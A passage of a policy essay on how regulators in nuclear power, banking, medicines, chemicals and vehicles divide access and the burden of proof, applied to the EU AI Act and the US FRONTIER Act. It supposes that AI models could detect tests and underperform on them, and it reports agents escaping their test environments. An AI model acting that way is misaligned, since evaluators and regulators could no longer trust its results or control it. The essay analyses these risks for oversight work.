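| US banks | Accounts, loan files, internal systems and staff | The bank, with examiners checking | The bank if it wants approval for a merger; the regulator if it wants a formal order against the bank |
| US nuclear plants | The whole site, all year round | The operator | The operator if it wants a licence; the regulator if it wants an order against a licensed plant |
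| US medicines | Trial data, trial sites and factories | The company | The company, when it applies to sell the drug |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Any substance on sale, plus what firms report | Mostly the regulator | The regulator |
| EU chemicals since 2007 | Any substance on sale, plus the firm's registration file | The company | The company for registration; the authorities if they want a new restriction |
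| US vehicle safety | Any car on sale, plus the maker's records | The maker certifies its cars and the regulator tests some of them | The regulator |
| US vehicle emissions | Test cars and any car on sale | The maker | The maker if it wants a certificate; the regulator if it wants a penalty |

### Inspectors who work on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in the United States. Under its rules, the operator must give them office space and the same access as regular plant employees. This arrangement is close to the one METR has at Anthropic, except that a nuclear operator can't refuse it. The operator still writes the safety analysis, tests the equipment and reports the faults, and an applicant for a licence must give the NRC reasonable assurance that the plant will be safe.

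In 2001, after engineers found cracks in the reactor lids of similar plants, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection by the end of the year. The operator objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

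The NRC's Inspector General concluded later that year that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. The official standard was only whether the agency still had reasonable assurance of safety. The burden of proof had therefore moved from the operator to the regulator without any change in the rules, even though the NRC had its own inspectors at the plant.

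Something similar happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's examiners had good access and had found many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, supervisors kept accumulating evidence when they should have acted. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof.

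Neither case shows that access caused the delay, but both suggest a risk for AI regulators with staff inside a company. A developer could argue that inspectors who had been there for a year would have found any serious danger. The inspectors' silence would then count in the developer's favour, even if they had spent the year on something else.

The Federal Reserve also measures risk for itself. In its annual stress tests, it takes data from large banks and uses its own models to estimate their losses in a severe recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. A bank that thinks its estimate is too harsh can ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider, but the bank has to make the case. The regulator has taken over much of the analysis, while the bank still supplies the data and bears much of the burden of uncertainty.

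### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect the sites of a clinical trial, compare patients' records with the submitted results and reanalyse the data. The company still has to run the trials and show that its drug is safe and effective. If the tests fail to show that the drug is safe, the FDA can refuse it without showing that it is harmful.

American law once divided the burden differently. Under a 1938 act, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the default favoured release, because the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

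An American company applied to sell thalidomide under that arrangement in September 1960, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the evidence inadequate. Each new submission restarted the 60 days. Doctors in other countries did not link the drug to severe birth defects until late 1961, so Kelsey had no evidence of those defects when she first objected. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through by missing a deadline. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

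A drug company is in a stronger position once its drug is on the market. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence and required a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the company contested this and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. A similar dispute over an AI model could outlast the model's commercial life, so the rule on whether the model can stay on the market during the dispute might matter more than the final decision.

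### Chemicals under opposite rules

With chemicals, outsiders come closest to not needing the firm's permission, because anyone with a suitable laboratory can buy a substance and test it. Yet the United States and the EU made different choices about who should carry the burden of proof, which they would have had little reason to do if access settled the question.

Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, an American company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but didn't have to test the chemical first. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. The agency could order a company to run tests, but it generally first needed evidence that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates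 for Congress, found that by 2005 the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews.

To restrict a chemical already on sale, the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, mainly because the EPA hadn't adequately considered less burdensome alternatives. The dangers of asbestos were already well known, so the agency's difficulty had little to do with access to the substance.

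The EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it and submit safety data, with more data required for larger quantities. For some of the most worrying substances, a company also needs authorisation, for which it has to show that it controls the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Even under REACH, authorities that want to restrict other uses have to show that the risk is unacceptable.

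REACH produced far more data than the American law had, but the European Chemicals Agency has often found important information missing when it checks registration files. A company can meet a duty to produce evidence by submitting very little if nobody checks the file closely. Better access and more inspectors would therefore make the burden of proof on companies more effective.

Congress changed the American rules on chemicals in 2016. The EPA now has to reach a decision on a new chemical before a company can sell it, and can order tests more easily. Congress moved part of the burden of proof to companies because the old rules had left too many substances untested, even though laboratories still had access to them.

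### Safety tests for cars

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet safety standards and don't need the government's approval to sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If the agency finds a fault, it can order a recall, but if the maker refuses, the agency has to prove its case in court.

The government lost such a case against General Motors over the brakes on more than a million of its 1980 cars. It argued that the rear wheels tended to lock and make the cars skid. In 1987 a judge ruled that the government hadn't proved a defect, and an appeals court agreed the following year. The government had been able to test the cars and read drivers' complaints, but the evidence still left enough doubt for the burden of persuasion to matter.

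This system has an advantage that AI testing lacks. For many safety standards, the law specifies a test procedure and a measurable limit, such as the maximum force allowed on a crash-test dummy at a particular speed. The manufacturer and the agency can run the same test and expect similar results.

### The Volkswagen diesels

Under emissions rules, by contrast, a carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a car. Volkswagen obtained certificates for its diesels with laboratory results that met the limits, but the cars contained software that recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls while it ran.

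The discovery began with outsiders who had no special access. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, commissioned West Virginia University researchers to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars with portable instruments as the cars drove in traffic on American roads. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made an instrument fault less likely. Both Volkswagens had passed emissions tests in California's laboratory.

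These results showed a discrepancy but not its cause. The California Air Resources Board and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain, and the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It began a voluntary recall in December 2014 to update the software. California retested the cars the following May and found that their emissions were still too high.

The regulators then told Volkswagen that they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. Until then, Volkswagen could keep selling cars while it offered explanations, but now each unconvincing explanation delayed its new models. The company admitted on 3 September 2015 that it had installed the software, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

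In *How They Did It* (2017), Moritz Contag and colleagues later examined the software and found code that compared a car's progress with the profiles of official tests. Access to the software let them explain the mechanism in much more detail, but only after road tests had given people a reason to look for it.

Each check did something the others couldn't easily have done. The road tests were run outside the official procedure, so the software didn't recognise them. California's retests showed that a simple repair hadn't fixed the problem. The power to withhold a certificate made further delay expensive for Volkswagen, which helped force an admission that the road tests alone hadn't produced.

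The Volkswagen case supports putting some of the burden on the firm, but it shows how that can fail. The company already had to produce evidence before it could sell the cars, and for years that evidence was misleading. An AI developer could produce misleading evidence unintentionally if its model had learned to recognise tests and underperform on them. Testers of AI models also have no equivalent of the road test for many dangerous abilities. For example, they can't let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it succeeds.

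### Auditors whom the company pays

A company prepares its own financial accounts, and a private outside auditor examines its records and gives an opinion on the accounts. If the auditor can't get enough evidence, it can qualify its opinion or decline to give one. American securities regulators generally won't accept annual accounts from a listed company without an opinion, so the company bears the consequences of an inconclusive audit even if nobody has shown that its figures are wrong.

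The weak point of outside audits is the auditor's independence. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. They prefer the example of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

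For AI, they propose that the leading companies each pay about 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a common fund. They estimate that this would have been $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate after a set period with one company. This would do more to reduce assessors' dependence on companies for fees than for access. Assessors would still need a company's permission to examine its systems, and might still hope to work there one day.

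Someone also has to check the auditors. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### The EU's power to test models itself

The EU's AI Act combines duties on the developer with a right for the regulator to run its own tests. Article 55 contains the additional duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters, including one from the Portuguese newspaper ECO, that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, to monitor the models after release and to report incidents (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI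 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Developers can follow the Code of Practice, which sets 20 business days for most outside tests, or comply in another way.

The Commission's powers to enforce these parts of the Act began on 2 August 2026. Before then, it depended on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement.

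The European Commission's *Article 92* now lets the AI Office demand access to a model, but only for two purposes. The office may evaluate whether the provider is complying with the law, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The condition for compliance checks is easier to meet than the one that held back the EPA, because a lack of information can itself justify a test.

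*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for very deep access to a model, including its weights, its source code and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can demand everything the company's employees can see, and can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

On paper, this goes further than any of the voluntary arrangements of 2026, including METR's at Anthropic. Finding people to use the access may be harder. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators work regularly with the companies. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but it could reduce the already small number of experts available.

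The Act doesn't make developers wait for the European Commission's approval before they release a model. Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards when its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Neither standard requires proof that the model is dangerous. A regulator might reasonably have a serious concern about a model like B in the earlier calculation, for which the results stayed inconclusive even after fine-tuning.

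The Commission has more to prove to fine a company. It has to set out preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market earlier, on an initial finding that the provider has broken the law. In both cases, the Commission has to show a breach of a duty, which may be much easier than showing that a model is dangerous. A developer that skipped required outside testing could be in breach even if its model is harmless.

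So the Act puts most of the duty to produce evidence on developers, but the Commission must make the case for intervening. The Act lightens the Commission's burden by letting it act on a well-founded concern and penalise poor testing directly.

### Whether the Commission has used it

The AI Office has begun with written questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The requests covered outside evaluations and monitoring, among other things, and providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Under the Act, the Office can use these requests to demand any documents a provider needs to demonstrate its compliance. A provider that refuses to answer or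 gives misleading answers can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

In November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the agents that had escaped from their test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. That weakens the premise that developers know more, at least for these incidents, but it doesn't make the Commission better informed, and the companies still hold the logs an investigator would need.

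By December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to Bloomberg's sources, though these could slip to January. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*), so the Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to test a model in these cases. Nobody yet knows how a company would respond to a demand for its weights, or how good the resulting tests would be.

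### The FRONTIER Act

The main American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would give much of the judging to private organisations. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it comes from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits.

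Under the measure described in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That wording seems to put the burden on the developer, because an auditor that couldn't tell whether the protocols were rigorous enough couldn't make the finding. OpenAI supported the audits in September but didn't endorse the whole bill.

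The consequences of failing an audit matter just as much. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this kind of private verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If the government could intervene only at that point, a developer might fail to satisfy its auditor and still release its model. The burden of persuasion would then affect the audit report more than the decision to release the model.

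The bill would also license competing auditors and let the government revoke a licence for poor work. Competition could improve auditors' methods, but it could also reward auditors who are easy to satisfy. The threat of losing a licence helps only if someone can detect a poor audit before a disaster happens. For rare catastrophes, that probably means a public body has to repeat some of the audits with the same access the auditor had.

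An audit could also affect the burden of proof in lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers some legal protection if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Someone harmed by a certified model would then have had a harder case to make. Under such a rule, a weak audit would both miss a danger and shift part of the burden onto the people it harmed. Another California bill, AB 1405, addressed who may call themselves an auditor by proposing a state register.

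### Why the comparison has limits

The industry cases show that outside access and the burden of proof can be combined in many ways, but they are poor evidence about which combination works best. The United States and the EU regulated chemicals differently, but their agencies also had different budgets, courts and political support. The best-known cases are also mostly failures. A plant that the NRC closed in time is unlikely to prompt an Inspector General's report, and a regulator that wrongly kept a safe product off the market may never learn of its mistake.

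The biggest difference between AI and these other industries is that AI's tests are less settled. The FDA and a drug company can agree in writing on the design of a trial before it starts, including what result would count as success. Carmakers know in advance the speed at which their cars will be crash-tested. Competent testers of an AI model's dangerous capabilities can still disagree about which software to run the model in, how long to keep trying, and whether a run in which the model cheated counts as a success.

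The methods for deep access are just as new. On 27 November, the European Commission's AI Office issued a *Call for participants*, inviting experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The workshop's questions include what evaluators should have access to, how long they should stay and when a company may redact their findings. The Commission can already demand employee-level access by law, but it is still asking how evaluators should use it.

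Without agreed tests, the burden of proof is harder to meet, whichever side bears it. If developers had to prove safety as drug companies do, but had no agreed trial to run, the regulator could always ask for one more test. A regulator that had to prove danger could spend years building a case while the product stayed on sale, as the EPA did with asbestos. AI models also change faster than medicines. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that findings should lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold.

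Regulators could copy the FDA's practice of agreeing on a test in advance, even before deciding who should carry the burden of proof. Before testing a model, the developer and the testing body would write down the tasks, the tools, the amount of fine-tuning, how to treat cheating and what score would decide the result. They would sometimes choose a bad test, but neither side could change the standard after seeing the score. Each bad test would also show what to change in the next agreement.
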